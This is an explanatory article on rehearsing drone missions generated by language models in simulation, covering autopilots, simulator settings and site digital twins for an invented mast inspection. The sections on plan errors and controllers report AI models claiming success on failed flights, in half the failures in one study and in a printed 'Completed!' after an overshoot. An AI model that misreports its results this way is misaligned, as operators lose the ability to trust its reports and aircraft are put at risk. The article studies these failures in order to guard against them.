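# Testing language-model-generated drone missions in simulation before flight

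## From a written request to a rehearsed drone mission

A language model is an AI system that produces text or program code from a written request. When the request describes a flight, the output can be a drone mission that the aircraft can carry out. To rehearse the mission before a real flight, the operator runs it on a simulated aircraft, looks at where the aircraft went, and then corrects the mission, discards it or lets it go ahead. Engineers have long tested flight software this way. Rehearsal now also lets people check missions that they requested from a language model but may be unable to read.

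Generating drone missions with a language model is appealing because it saves labour. *AI Large Language Models for control of uncrewed aerial systems* (Crase, Pywell and Rosser, 2025) describes a drone that has to follow 100 km of coastline to look for sharks off suburban beaches. A human planner would have to place hundreds of waypoints, the positions that the aircraft flies to in order. A purpose-built vision system could follow the coast instead, but specialists would have to develop it and it could do nothing else. A language model might be able to carry out the task from a one-sentence request.

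The running example is a smaller job, an invented inspection of a radio mast. The operator types:

> Fly to the radio mast 2 km away, photograph it from four sides at 10 m distance and 30 m above ground, then return and land.

### From the request to the motors

The language model turns the written request into a mission plan, which here means any output the drone is meant to carry out. The plan goes to the autopilot, the software on the drone that keeps it stable and carries out commands. PX4 and ArduPilot are the main open-source autopilots. Both use a messaging standard called MAVLink. A ground computer uses it to send commands, such as to take off or fly to a coordinate, and the aircraft uses it to report its position, battery level and flight mode. The autopilot compares the aircraft's position with its target position, calculates the tilt and thrust needed to correct the difference,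 and sets the speed of each motor.

These layers run at very different speeds. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server through which many different language models can command PX4 and ArduPilot aircraft. In this system, the model works on a timescale of seconds, while the autopilot's stabilising loops run on board hundreds of times a second and need neither the model nor the network. A late or poor answer from the model therefore does not tip the aircraft over. A bad plan usually leaves the aircraft stable but sends it to the wrong place.

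Researchers disagree about how much of the chain to hand to the model. In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the model only talks with the pilot and extracts the places to visit and the constraints. Conventional algorithms then choose the route, steer it around restricted airspace and add take-off and landing patterns, and the pilot can change the result at each stage. The paper calls this level 1 of a five-level scale that ends with the model as autopilot. Ramos Silva and Burke put their own system at level 4, because the model issues flight commands to a real aircraft while a safety pilot stands by. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, a survey by Han, Quan and colleagues (2026), takes the cautious view that the model should interpret the request and specialised modules must guarantee that the flight is physically possible. Working developers seem to agree. Of the 52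 who answered a questionnaire for *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025), 82.7% preferred using the model as an onboard assistant to giving it direct control.

### Three forms of mission plan

The simplest plan is a waypoint file. The operator uploads it, the autopilot stores it, and the aircraft then flies it without further help from the model. For the mast mission, with the mast due north of the launch point, it could look like this (a real file would give latitude and longitude):

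| Item | Command | Metres east | Metres north | Metres above launch point | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take off | 0 | 0 | 30 | |
| 2 | Fly to | 0 | 1990 | 30 | Face north, photograph |
| 3 | Fly to | 10 | 2000 | 30 | Face west, photograph |
| 4 | Fly to | 0 | 2010 | 30 | Face south, photograph |
| 5 | Fly to | −10 | 2000 | 30 | Face east, photograph |
| 6 | Return and land | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

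A plan can also be a program, often in Python. It would loop over four compass directions and compute each viewpoint from the position of the mast, instead of listing all four. Programs can also branch, for instance to retake a blurred photograph, but a reader has to work through the arithmetic to see the flight path. Some designers restrict what the model may write. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), TypeFly confines the model to a tiny drone language with commands such as takeoff, move, rotate and sense. That brings the time to generate a plan below half a second, roughly a tenth of what free-form code takes.

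The model can also issue commands one at a time during the flight, without a finished plan, reading the aircraft's reports in between. This lets it react to events, but it must also time its commands. Ramos Silva and Burke had to add an explicit "wait" command to their server. They report that without one, a model sends the fly-to command immediately after the take-off command, and the aircraft flies into the ground before it has gained height.

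Some systems combine planning in advance with calling the model during the mission. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) has the model write the whole list of commands in one pass. For "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", the list is takeoff(5), then forward(3). Ordinary software carries out the commands and calls the model again only if one fails.

The form of the model's output affects how much a rehearsal shows about the real flight. An operator can save a waypoint file or program that passes in simulation and fly it unchanged. When the model issues commands one at a time, the rehearsal is only a sample of how it responds to the request, and the next run may produce different commands.

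### Why a plan that reads well can be wrong

If the operator meant 10 m as a safety distance, the mast plan violates it on every move between viewpoints. The aircraft flies in a straight line from the south side to the east side, which cuts the corner, and halfway along it is 10/√2, or about 7.1 m, from the mast. An autopilot would still accept the plan, which has the right number of photographs, sensible coordinates and a return leg.

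A worse fault is that the plan sets the height at 30 m above the launch point, when the operator asked for 30 m above ground. If the ground at the mast is 15 m higher than the launch point, the aircraft takes its pictures at half the requested height, and if it is 30 m higher, the aircraft flies into the hillside. Many masts also have guy wires, the steel cables that hold them upright, but none appear in the request or the plan.

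Published examples show the same kind of error in code. In *ChatGPT for Robotics*, Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for a program that flies a drone to a goal around obstacles. The first version is tidy and well commented, but it computes the direction of travel in degrees and passes it to a cosine function that expects radians, so a step meant for 30° goes off at about 279°. It also subtracts an x coordinate from a y coordinate. Neither mistake raises an error in Python.

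Sometimes even a careful reader who checks a program against the documentation would miss a fault. Ramos Silva and Burke found that the documentation of a widely used drone library gives remaining battery as a fraction between 0 and 1, but with one ArduPilot version the library returned 77.0 when the battery was at 77%. A program that sends the drone home when the value drops below 0.25 follows the documentation, but with that version it would, in practice, never send the drone home.

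The operator also cannot rely on the model to notice a failure. When Crase and colleagues had GPT-4o and several open models write flight code for a simulated ArduPilot quadcopter in 2025, the models could not consistently complete a simple out-and-back flight on the first attempt. In one failure, the aircraft kept climbing while the model treated the flight north and every later step as done. Newer models do much better. In the 2026 simulations by Ramos Silva and Burke, eight of eleven models completed at least 90% of the trials on six flying missions. The eleven included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the gain must come from the interface, since these models picked from ready-made commands instead of writing their own code. Across all the models and missions in that study, 123 of 1,037 scored trials failed, and in half of those failures the model still told the operator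 that it had succeeded.

### Why crash a simulated aircraft

The practical answer to these problems is to fly the plan in simulation first, where a crash costs nothing. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues made the economic case for simulation in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), though they were writing about autopilot software rather than language models. Faults found in the field are expensive, and their extreme example is the ExoMars lander, which crashed in 2016 at a cost of about $350 million. Investigators later recreated the circumstances in simulation, and the simulated lander crashed too.

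The same reasoning applies to a small drone, though the sums are smaller. Ramos Silva and Burke write that a real flight uses up a flight window, a charged battery and a safety pilot's attention, and may break the aircraft. The mast mission covers about 4 km, which takes nearly seven minutes at 10 m/s. ArduPilot's own automated tests run the simulated clock at ten times normal speed. At that rate the mission would take about 40 seconds, and an operator could try dozens of variations in a morning.

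Moving from the simulator to the real aircraft can also be very easy. Crase and colleagues point out that the difference may be a single port number or network address, so a field laptop could test a new plan in simulation and then send it to the drone, even while the drone is in the air. This also means that a mistyped address can send an untested plan to a real aircraft.

### The steps of a rehearsal

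1. Check the plan without flying it. Software can confirm that the plan parses, that the autopilot supports every command, and that all positions and heights stay within set limits.
2. Fly it in simulation. Usually the real autopilot code runs on an ordinary computer (software-in-the-loop, or SITL); sometimes it runs on its own circuit board (hardware-in-the-loop, or HITL).
3. Judge the flight from the recorded track and photographs, never from the model's account of it. The rule, program or judge that decides is the test oracle.
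4. Repair what failed, by hand or by sending the failure back to the model. Then start again at step 1, since a repair can introduce a new fault.
5. Stress-test the plan that passed. A mast inspection that works in still air with a full battery may not work in a headwind with an old one.
6. Release it, or refuse to. Somebody decides whether the real aircraft may fly this exact plan, in what conditions, and who has to be watching.

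### What a "pass" can mean

When people say a plan "passed", they may mean that it is valid, that it does what the operator intended, or that the real aircraft will fly it safely. Confirming one of these does not confirm the others.

Validity is the easiest to establish, and a program can check it. Uysal and colleagues put a separate safety check between the plan and the autopilot, with an allowed height range and a geofence, a virtual boundary around the take-off point. The check catches well-formed plans that would leave the permitted space, but it would miss the mast plan, which would hit the hillside while still inside any reasonable boundary.

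Whether the flight matches what the operator meant depends on how strictly it is judged. In the benchmark by Ramos Silva and Burke, an aircraft counts as having arrived when it is within 20 m of its target. That tolerance is fair for a 60 m flight across a field but would be useless around the mast. A 20 m circle around the southern viewpoint includes the mast and reaches the viewpoint on the far side, so an aircraft that had hit the mast could count as having arrived.

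Simulation can't fully establish that a mission is safe to fly, because the simulator contains only what somebody put into it. If nobody modelled the guy wires, the simulated aircraft flies straight through where they would be. The published evidence is also thinnest on safety in real flight. Ramos Silva and Burke ran more than 1,000 simulated trials, but their main test across models on real aircraft consisted of ten flights. All ten succeeded, in a netted cage with a safety pilot who could override the aircraft. They treat the real flights as demonstrations and don't compute a success rate from them, which seems right.

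### From demonstrations to validation systems

The practice is recent. In 2023 Vemprala and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, connected ChatGPT to AirSim, a drone simulator, and had it inspect a wind turbine from 12 m away at a height of 50 m, a task similar to the mast mission. They already recommended the basic loop, in which a person reads the code or runs it in simulation, tells the model what is wrong, and only then puts the code on the robot. They used the simulator mainly to show that the model could fly a drone at all. In the same year Tazir, Mancas and Dutoit connected ChatGPT to PX4 and another simulator, Gazebo.

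Early models often called Python functions that did not exist, so most builders put a simplified set of commands between the model and the drone. By 2025, Crase and colleagues judged that this layer might no longer be necessary and proposed simulation as the safeguard instead. Other projects kept adding structure. *AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026), for example, gives the model exact command definitions, flight limits and a description of the site, because plain prompting led to wrong calls and unsafe flight logic.

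In 2026, designs began to include checking. *OmniDroneX* (2026), a proposal for a drone service, dedicates a layer to validation and digital twins, which are simulated copies of particular sites and aircraft. In October, *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) presented a system mainly for testing generated missions, first as programs and then as simulated flights. Everyday use lags well behind these designs. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, about 40% of developers had tried to use language models in drone projects, and 19% of teams had deployed the result. The 19% figure is consistent with four of the 21 who had tried.

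## Setting up the autopilot and the simulator

The operator rehearses the mast mission on a laptop by running the autopilot with a simulator that replaces the aircraft and the air around it. The setup of the two programs determines which faults the rehearsal can reveal.

### One cycle of the loop

In SITL, the real autopilot code receives artificial sensor readings and sends its motor commands to a physics model. One cycle goes like this:

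1. The simulator computes the motion. It adds up the forces on the aircraft and divides by the mass. If the mast drone has a mass of 2 kg, gravity pulls it down with about 19.6 N. Rotors pushing up with 21.6 N leave 2 N over, so it accelerates upwards at 1 m/s².
2. The simulator turns the true motion into sensor readings, usually by adding errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End UAV Simulation for Visual SLAM and Navigation*, model a gyroscope, which measures rotation, as ω_measured = ω_true + b + n. Here n is random noise, new for every reading, and b is a bias that drifts slowly.
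3. The state estimator, the part of the autopilot that combines sensor readings into one estimate of position, speed and attitude, updates that estimate.
4. The controllers compare the estimate with the target from the mission plan and work out a command for each motor.
5. The simulator converts the motor commands into thrust and starts the next cycle.

ArduPilot's simulator runs 1,200 cycles per simulated second by default, as set in the source file *SITL.cpp*. The mast mission lasts about 400 seconds, so it takes about 480,000 cycles.

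Every simulated flight has two tracks, the true one computed by the simulator and the one estimated by the autopilot. *仿真*, the simulation chapter of PX4's documentation, describes the HIL_STATE_QUATERNION message, which carries the true position and attitude so that engineers can compare them with the estimates. The operator needs the true track to measure the distance to the mast. If the estimated position is 3 m off, the autopilot's record can show a safe 10 m when the actual distance was 7 m.

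### Simulated time

PX4 and its simulators run in lockstep, meaning each waits for the other's message before it continues. The simulator sends sensor readings, PX4 does a round of estimation and control, and the simulator moves the aircraft only when the motor commands arrive. If the laptop stalls for a second, simulated time stops too, so the stall does not make the aircraft crash.

Lockstep also lets the operator pause the flight or speed it up. PX4_SIM_SPEED_FACTOR sets the speed in PX4, and SIM_SPEEDUP sets it in ArduPilot. The maximum speed depends on the computer. An older PX4 guide gives 6 to 10 times normal speed for a powerful desktop and 3 to 4 times for a notebook. The mast mission would take about two minutes on a notebook.

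Running the simulation at high speed can cause failures unrelated to the plan. ArduPilot's *Using Simulation Parameters to Control the Simulation* warns that message traffic can overwhelm MAVProxy, a ground-station program, and the simulated aircraft then reacts as if it had lost contact with the ground. Lowering the speed usually fixes this. When Gazebo supplies the physics for ArduPilot, the operator may have to change the speed settings in both programs. One forum user, in *Multi-vehicle faster-than-real-time SITL with Gazebo Harmonic*, ran the simulation faster than real time by raising ArduPilot's speed setting and changing Gazebo's real-time factor.

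The language model is outside the lockstep, so the simulation doesn't wait for it when it issues commands during the flight. If the model takes 3 seconds to answer while the simulation runs at ten times normal speed, 30 simulated seconds pass, and an aircraft moving at 10 m/s covers 300 m before the next command. A Python program that waits 5 seconds by the computer's clock has the same problem.

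A slow computer causes the opposite error. *PX4 Lockstep Mode*, from the documentation of the camera-oriented drone simulator Project AirSim, recommends a clock that advances only with each sensor update. If that clock runs at half speed, the 3-second answer takes only 1.5 simulated seconds, and the model appears to react faster than it would in the air. An operator can therefore rehearse an uploaded waypoint file at any speed, but should run a model that commands the flight step by step at normal speed.

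### What each simulator can test

The simplest choice is the physics model that comes with the autopilot. PX4's model is called SIH, for simulation-in-hardware, although it also runs on an ordinary computer. According to PX4's *SIH Simulation*, it runs inside PX4 without graphics or any outside program and gives repeatable results. ArduPilot also has a built-in physics model. Both are good for checking the route, heights, timing and how the autopilot responds to problems. Neither includes a mast or a camera, so they can't show a collision with the mast or produce the photographs.

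Gazebo is a separate 3D robotics simulator in which the operator can add a solid mast with its guy wires, check for collisions and take the four photographs. It can also simulate lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Gazebo takes more work to set up than SIH and, according to PX4, is unstable on Apple's own processors, where SIH runs without trouble.

AirSim uses the Unreal game engine to produce realistic images. Feng, Snoussi and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* because they consider PX4 with Gazebo rudimentary by comparison. Their argument holds for a plan that depends on what the camera shows, such as a program that looks for a damaged antenna. For a list of waypoints, running the real autopilot code matters much more than realistic images.

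An operator can also use several simulators in turn. *AerialClaw*, a system in which a language model chooses the drone's next action, runs the same mission logic on a mock aircraft without physics, on PX4 with Gazebo, and on AirSim. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AerialClaw* using the mock aircraft for a quick look at the model's behavior, Gazebo for physics, and AirSim for camera work. For the mast mission, built-in physics is enough to find a wrong coordinate, and Gazebo can then show whether the aircraft clears the mast.

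### Which simulators are still maintained

Many tutorials and published studies use simulators that have since lost support. The name Gazebo can be confusing because it has referred to two programs. PX4 no longer recommends the older one, now called Gazebo Classic, and is leaving its maintenance to volunteers. Its replacement, the current Gazebo, was known for a time as Ignition. PX4 supports the Harmonic, Ionic and Jetty releases of the current Gazebo on Ubuntu 24.04. A tutorial uses the older program if its start command includes "gazebo-classic" and the current one if it includes "gz".

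Microsoft released AirSim in 2017 and announced in 2022 that it would archive the project. Researchers, including Feng and colleagues, still use AirSim, but PX4's *Community Supported Simulators* lists it among the simulators that the core developers neither maintain nor test, and describes it as needing a much more powerful computer than the others. Microsoft's intended successor, Project AirSim, is now open source. Its documentation, such as Project AirSim's *Battery sensor*, carries an MIT licence and copyright notices from Microsoft and IAMAI Consulting, the latter dated 2025. An operator who needs realistic images should start with Project AirSim rather than the original.

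Support can also depend on the firmware version. The PX4 1.17 documentation lists SIH as a volunteer project, while the current documentation lists it as a core one.

| Simulator | Use for the mast mission | Main limitation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX4 SIH | Route, heights, timing, failsafes | No mast or camera | Core team supports it; only the quadrotor model is stable |
| ArduPilot built-in physics | Route, heights, timing, failsafes | No mast or camera | Part of ArduPilot |
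| Gazebo | Collisions, photographs, lidar | Operator must build the scene | PX4's core team supports it |
| Gazebo Classic | Older projects | Ageing software | Volunteers only |
| AirSim | Repeating older studies | Heavy on the computer | Microsoft has dropped it; volunteers only in PX4 |
| Project AirSim | Realistic images | Smaller user base | Open source, with IAMAI Consulting |

### What hardware-in-the-loop adds

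PX4's *Hardware Simulation* describes two ways to run a simulation with the autopilot on its real circuit board (HITL). An external simulator can send sensor readings to the board over a cable, or the physics model can run on the board itself. Both run more of PX4's code than SITL does and can reveal faults that don't appear on a desktop computer.

One reason is processor load. The board has to run the estimator, the controllers, the logging and the radio links on one small processor, with less spare capacity than a laptop. If one task takes too long, a motor command may go out late. HITL also exercises the software drivers for the board's ports and memory card, and it uses the parameters stored on the board, including the failsafe settings. PX4's *Simulate Failsafes* contrasts this with SITL, where PX4 switches some failsafes off for convenience.

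In HITL, the air, the aircraft's motion and the sensor readings are still simulated. PX4 ignores the real sensors and blocks the motors, so the test won't reveal a badly calibrated compass, a chipped propeller or a worn battery. The operator should take the propellers off even though the motors are blocked.

HITL adds little when checking whether a language model's mission plan is right, because a waypoint that is 15 m too low is just as low on the real board. It is most useful after a firmware or hardware change. It runs at normal speed, so each mast rehearsal takes the full seven minutes. If the model's program will run on a second computer aboard the drone, that computer can be tested more simply on a desk, connected to a SITL aircraft.

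PX4 supports HITL less well than SITL. HITL with an external simulator requires Gazebo Classic or the older jMAVSim. Volunteers maintain both, as well as the option to simulate the physics on the flight controller itself.

### A plan tested on the wrong controller

AirSim uses its own simple flight controller unless the operator connects PX4 or ArduPilot. This controller reads the aircraft's exact position from the simulator, so it has no estimator that could go wrong. It also lacks the real aircraft's parameters and failsafes.

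Suppose the language model writes the mast mission for this controller. The first leg might be:

`client.moveToPositionAsync(1990, 0, -30, 10)`

This command sends the aircraft 1,990 m north and 30 m up at 10 m/s. The height is given as −30 because AirSim measures it downwards. The flight passes in simulation, but PX4 doesn't accept this command, so someone has to translate it. Heights in a PX4 waypoint mission are measured upwards, so copying the −30 unchanged would direct the aircraft to a point 30 m below the launch site.

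A direct translation into a program can fail too. An external program controlling PX4 must send it a steady stream of messages, at least two a second, or PX4 starts a failsafe. Some libraries resend the target automatically. Without one, a program that sends one target and waits for the aircraft to arrive would work in AirSim but fail soon after taking control of the real drone.

Feng and colleagues leave this question open because they ran all their generated commands through AirSim's own interface and left real aircraft for later work. In one of their printed examples, their model, a version of the small open model CodeT5, was asked to move the drone forward 2 metres but generated a command to fly at 2 m/s for 2 seconds, which is about 4 m. The system then printed "Completed!" An extra 2 m would use up a fifth of the safety distance at the mast.

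The flight log is the quickest way to find out which controller flew. PX4 and ArduPilot write their own logs in SITL as they do in the air, so a run that left no such log probably didn't use the real autopilot code. *AerialClaw* automates a similar check with a start-up script that confirms the link to PX4 works, so that the system can't switch to the mock aircraft without warning.

### Set-up procedure for the mast mission

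1. Match the firmware. Read the version number from the aircraft, save its full parameter file, and build the simulated autopilot from that version, even if a newer one exists. The battery reading that Ramos Silva and Burke found to be wrong by a factor of 100 came from a mismatch with one ArduPilot version.

2. Choose the right airframe. ArduPilot's *Using SITL* points out that the frame type selects both the parameters and the physics. If the operator leaves it out, ArduPilot loads a default aircraft.

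3. Load the aircraft's parameters. In ArduPilot, this command adds the file and wipes earlier changes:

   `sim_vehicle.py -v ArduCopter -f quad --add-param-file=mast.parm -w`

To set a parameter in PX4, the operator can set a variable named PX4_PARAM_ followed by the parameter's name. The operator should leave out sensor calibration and ID numbers, because the simulated sensors have their own, and keep a list of everything left out.

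4. Set the mass, thrust and speed limits. The mass must include the camera and battery, and it is usually in the simulator's model of the aircraft, not in the flight parameters. An error here is easy to miss. If the model is too light, the autopilot simply uses less throttle and the route looks normal, but the aircraft has more power in reserve than the real one. Comparing the hover throttle with a log from a real flight will show the difference.

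5. Set the launch point. ArduPilot's default is a field in Canberra, 584 m above sea level. PX4 reads the position from PX4_HOME_LAT, PX4_HOME_LON and PX4_HOME_ALT.

6. Send the plan the way it will go to the real drone, with the same ground station or language-model server and the same library. By default, PX4 in SITL uses port 14550 for ground stations and 14540 for other programs, and keeps its traffic on the one computer. To guard against a mistyped address, a script can first ask ArduPilot for SIM_SPEEDUP. Ordinary flight firmware has no such parameter, so if no value comes back, the script should stop.

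7. Record everything. That means the autopilot's log, the true track, the photographs, the plan, the written request, the name and date of the language model, and the version and settings of each program.

8. Reset between runs. ArduPilot stores changed parameters in a file called eeprom.bin, so a 10 m/s wind from one test is still blowing after a restart unless the operator wipes it with -w. PX4's simulated parameters go back to their defaults after the command "make clean". The operator then has to reload the aircraft's values. Restart the simulator, and start a new conversation with the language model too, or the last attempt may influence the next.

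9. Test the set-up itself. Fly a simple mission twice and compare the tracks. Then, in Gazebo, fly a plan that goes straight through the mast. If that plan passes, the mast is not solid or nobody is checking for collisions.

### Default settings that make a rehearsal too easy

Developers often choose forgiving defaults so that they can test one thing at a time. PX4's simulated battery, for instance, stops draining at half charge so that low-battery reactions don't interrupt other tests. This suits someone working on the autopilot, but it hides battery problems from someone who wants to know whether the drone will get home from the mast.

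ArduPilot's values below come from a 2024 version of *SITL.cpp*.

| Setting | Default | What the mast rehearsal misses |
|---|---|---|
| PX4: SIM_BAT_MIN_PCT | 50% | The battery never runs low |
| PX4: SYS_FAILURE_EN | Off | The operator can't inject sensor failures |
| PX4 SIH: PX4_SIH_TERRAIN | No terrain file, so flat ground | The hillside isn't there |
| PX4 SIH: SENS_GNSS0_DELAY | 0 | Satellite positions arrive instantly |
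| ArduPilot: SIM_WIND_SPD, SIM_WIND_TURB | 0 | The air is perfectly still |
| ArduPilot: SIM_BATT_VOLTAGE | Constant 12.6 V | The voltage doesn't sag under load |
| ArduPilot: SIM_GPS_NOISE, SIM_GPS_DRIFTALT | 0 | Satellite height has no added error |
| ArduPilot: SIM_MAG_RND | 0 | The compass has no added noise, even beside a steel mast |
| ArduPilot: SIM_ACC1_RND, SIM_GYR1_RND, SIM_VIB_MOT_MAX | 0 | The motors add no vibration |
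| ArduPilot: SIM_UART_LOSS | 0 | Serial links lose no data |

Some defaults are more realistic. ArduPilot's simulated barometer has 0.2 m of noise, and its satellite positions arrive 100 milliseconds late.

PX4 also reacts by default when the simulated aircraft loses its data link or remote control. Operators may set NAV_DLL_ACT and NAV_RCL_ACT to 0 to keep this from interfering with automatic runs that have no ground station connected, but those runs then don't test what the aircraft does when it loses contact.

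Wind needs careful setup in every simulator. In SIH, the operator sets it with SIH_WIND_N and SIH_WIND_E, in metres per second. In Gazebo Classic, the operator has to add a wind plugin to the file that describes the scene, according to PX4's *Gazebo Classic Simulation*. ArduPilot reduces the wind below 60 m. With its default square-root profile, a setting of 10 m/s gives about 7 m/s at the mast mission's height of 30 m.

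Parameter names also change between versions. The 2024 code turns GPS off by setting SIM_GPS_DISABLE to 1, whereas ArduPilot's current guide sets SIM_GPS1_ENABLE to 0. An old test script might therefore leave GPS on in a new version, and the aircraft would pass the "lost GPS" test with its GPS working. The operator should read each value back from the simulator before take-off and save it with the log.

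## Building a digital copy of the site

A simulator's default world lacks the real mast site's slope, guy wires and trees, and any area that the drone must not enter. A digital twin adds them from measurements, though some engineers reserve the term for a copy that keeps exchanging data with the real thing. Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025) call a model that only receives data from the world a digital shadow in *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*. A site copy for rehearsal can be simpler still, a snapshot that was correct on the day of the survey.

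### What flat ground hides

Suppose the launch point is 200 m above sea level and the ground at the mast is at 212 m. The plan keeps the aircraft 30 m above the launch point, so it flies at 230 m and clears the ground at the mast by only 18 m. On flat simulated ground, height above the launch point and height above ground are the same, so the plan passes the test. With a terrain model, the operator can subtract the ground elevation from the aircraft's altitude above sea level all along the track and see that the clearance at the mast is 12 m too small.

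Those 12 m can also cause a crash. Suppose the ground around the mast is level, and a guy wire runs from 40 m up the mast to an anchor 30 m south of its base. At a height of h metres, the wire is 30 × (1 − h/40) metres from the mast. At the requested 30 m, that is 7.5 m, so the southern viewpoint, 10 m from the mast, is outside the wire. At 18 m, the wire is 16.5 m from the mast, and the aircraft, arriving from the south, hits it before reaching the viewpoint. If the operator had modelled the mast and wire perfectly but left the ground flat, the plan would still have passed in simulation.

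The simple fix is to fly 42 m above the launch point. The operator should then check the whole 2 km leg, since a ridge or a row of trees can block the path between two waypoints that are both high enough. ArduPilot can also hold a height above the terrain, but it then relies on its own stored terrain data, which may be coarser than the twin's.

### No-fly areas, radio and traffic

A no-fly area is invisible at the real site, so the operator must draw it in the digital copy as a volume with a boundary, a floor and a ceiling. *DroneReqValidator* (Zhang, Shivalingaiah and Agrawal, 2023) describes a testing tool that makes staying out of such areas a condition for passing. The user chooses a real region, the weather and the time of day, then the drone's sensors, and finally the limits, such as how far the drone may stray from its path. The tool simulates the mission and reports any violations.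 It gives the wind a single speed and direction, so it omits how wind changes around structures.

Some digital twins include radio coverage. *Accelerating Development in UAV Network Digital Twins with a Flexible Simulation Framework* (2025) calculates the signal strength from each of four base stations along a drone's route. A similar layer would help at the mast if it accounted for the hill, which may block the control link on the far side.

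Digital twins for inspection can also contain moving objects. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Traffic-Aware UAV Pavement Monitoring in Open-Traffic Conditions* (2026), a simulated drone inspects a road while vehicles hide parts of it. Each stretch of road has a visibility score between 0 and 1. The simulation is meant to compare responses to a hidden stretch, such as skipping it and returning later, before they are tried in the field.

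### Public elevation data and streamed maps

Russell Bernal and colleagues built their terrain model from US Geological Survey data, which are free to download and give a height every 1 to 10 m, depending on the area. A grid this coarse can miss a narrow ridge. The data also describe only bare earth, so the researchers used image recognition on satellite photographs to add woods, roads and buildings. All heights still came from the bare-earth data, so the model shows where the woods are but not how tall the trees are.

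The site model was tested on a Michigan farm by pointing a drone's camera at known coordinates and calculating which spot on the terrain was at the centre of the picture. The calculated spot was off by about 1.5 m horizontally on average and 4.2 m at worst, with a height error below 1 m. These figures include errors in the drone's position and camera angle as well as errors in the model.

The drone's own altitude readings were less reliable. On one day, the same aircraft reported 270, 272 and 280 m while standing on ground that was 274 to 275 m high in the model. Map error can't account for a 10 m spread in the drone's readings. The safety distance at the mast has to allow for both kinds of error.

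Streamed 3D maps need less work and look much better. Cesium, a plug-in for the Unreal game engine, loads Google's 3D map tiles for the coordinates the operator enters. A simulated drone can collide with the loaded map, according to *UAV-Borne Mapping Algorithms for Low-Altitude and High-Speed Drone Applications* (2024). For rural and thinly populated areas, where many radio masts stand, *Integrating urban digital twins with cloud-based geospatial dashboards for coastal resilience planning* (2024) recommends supplementing Google's tiles with a model made from the operator's own drone photographs.

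Map tiles also take time to stream. *AirZoo* (2026), a set of aerial images generated from streamed maps, was made with a simulator that moves the drone to each position and records only after the tiles have finished loading. Collision tests need a similar pause, because a drone flying at ten times normal speed might pass the mast before the detailed tile has loaded.

Two maps can also give different heights for the same place. In DroneReqValidator, Google's elevation data sometimes differed from the Cesium landscape, so simulated drones flew below the ground. A common cause is that one source measures height from mean sea level and another from the ellipsoid, the smooth mathematical surface that satellite positioning uses. The two heights can differ by tens of metres. A quick test is to place the simulated aircraft at the launch point and see whether it floats above the ground or sinks into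 it.

### Surveying the site

When public maps are too coarse, somebody has to measure the site. In photogrammetry, a drone takes many overlapping photographs. Software finds the same details in several of them, works out where the camera was each time, and calculates the position of each detail by triangulation. The output is a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. Errors are typically a few centimetres if the surveyor uses measured ground markers or very precise satellite positioning. Without either, the model can be metres out of place even though it looks right.

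A laser scanner measures distance by timing pulses of light, typically with errors of several centimetres. Unlike reconstruction from photographs, it needs no visible detail to match, and some pulses reach the ground through gaps in foliage. Glass is difficult for both methods because its reflections shift as the camera moves, and laser pulses go through it or bounce away. Leaves move in the wind between photographs and hide the branches behind them.

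Thin cables are the worst blind spot for the mast mission. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) copied four real outdoor sites in *HUGE-Bench* to test AI models that fly drones. Their survey drone flew about 85 m up and took photographs 5,280 pixels wide. If such a photograph covers 120 m of ground, each pixel covers 2.3 cm, and a guy wire 1 cm thick is less than half a pixel wide. A laser might pick up a few scattered points on the wire, but clean-up can remove them. Guo and colleagues deleted floating fragments and simplified their meshes to speed up route planning. This makes sense for buildings, but a badly scanned wire can look like a floating fragment.

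Cables are a danger to drones. In November 2026, an Amazon delivery drone hit one in a Detroit suburb and crashed onto a garage. Javed and Schwartz (2026) reported that it was a fibre-optic cable in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, while Betz (2026) referred to power lines in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*.

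The operator of the mast mission should therefore add the guy wires to the simulator by hand, using the mast's plans or measurements of where each wire starts and ends. Modeling each wire as a solid cylinder 1 m across leaves some room for sag and sway.

### The collision shape and the camera image

If the plan depends on what the camera sees, the twin also needs realistic images. Gaussian splatting can produce them from ordinary photographs or video. It represents a scene as a huge number of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. To find the colour C of one pixel, the software adds up the blobs along the line of sight, starting with the nearest:

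C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here c is a blob's colour and α is its opacity. If the first two blobs have opacities of 0.6 and 0.5, they supply 60% and 20% of the pixel's colour, and whatever lies behind them supplies the remaining 20%. The pixel can look right even when there is no solid surface that the aircraft could collide with.

Guo and colleagues therefore made two copies of each site in the same coordinates, one of blobs for camera images and one of mesh for collisions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GaussFly*, did the same for two rooms, which they filmed with a phone for four to five minutes each. They also forced the blobs to lie flat along surfaces. Without this step, the drone they trained in the copy collided more often.

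The two copies may not match. A guy wire can appear in the simulated photographs but be missing from the mesh, and then the simulated aircraft flies through a wire that the operator can see. The operator should therefore repeat the deliberate crash from the set-up test at several heights on the mast and against every wire.

A model made from photographs alone also has no true scale or direction. *FalconWing* (2025), which uses a small indoor aircraft, aligned its model with the real world using an 80 cm printed marker at a known position beside the runway. If the scale were 5% off, a distance of 10 m in the simulator could be 9.5 m at the mast.

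| Method | Work involved | Typical accuracy | What it may miss at the mast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public elevation data | Free download | One height every 1 to 10 m in the US | The mast, wires, trees, narrow ridges |
| Streamed 3D map | Entering coordinates | Varies by place | Wires, recent changes, possibly the mast |
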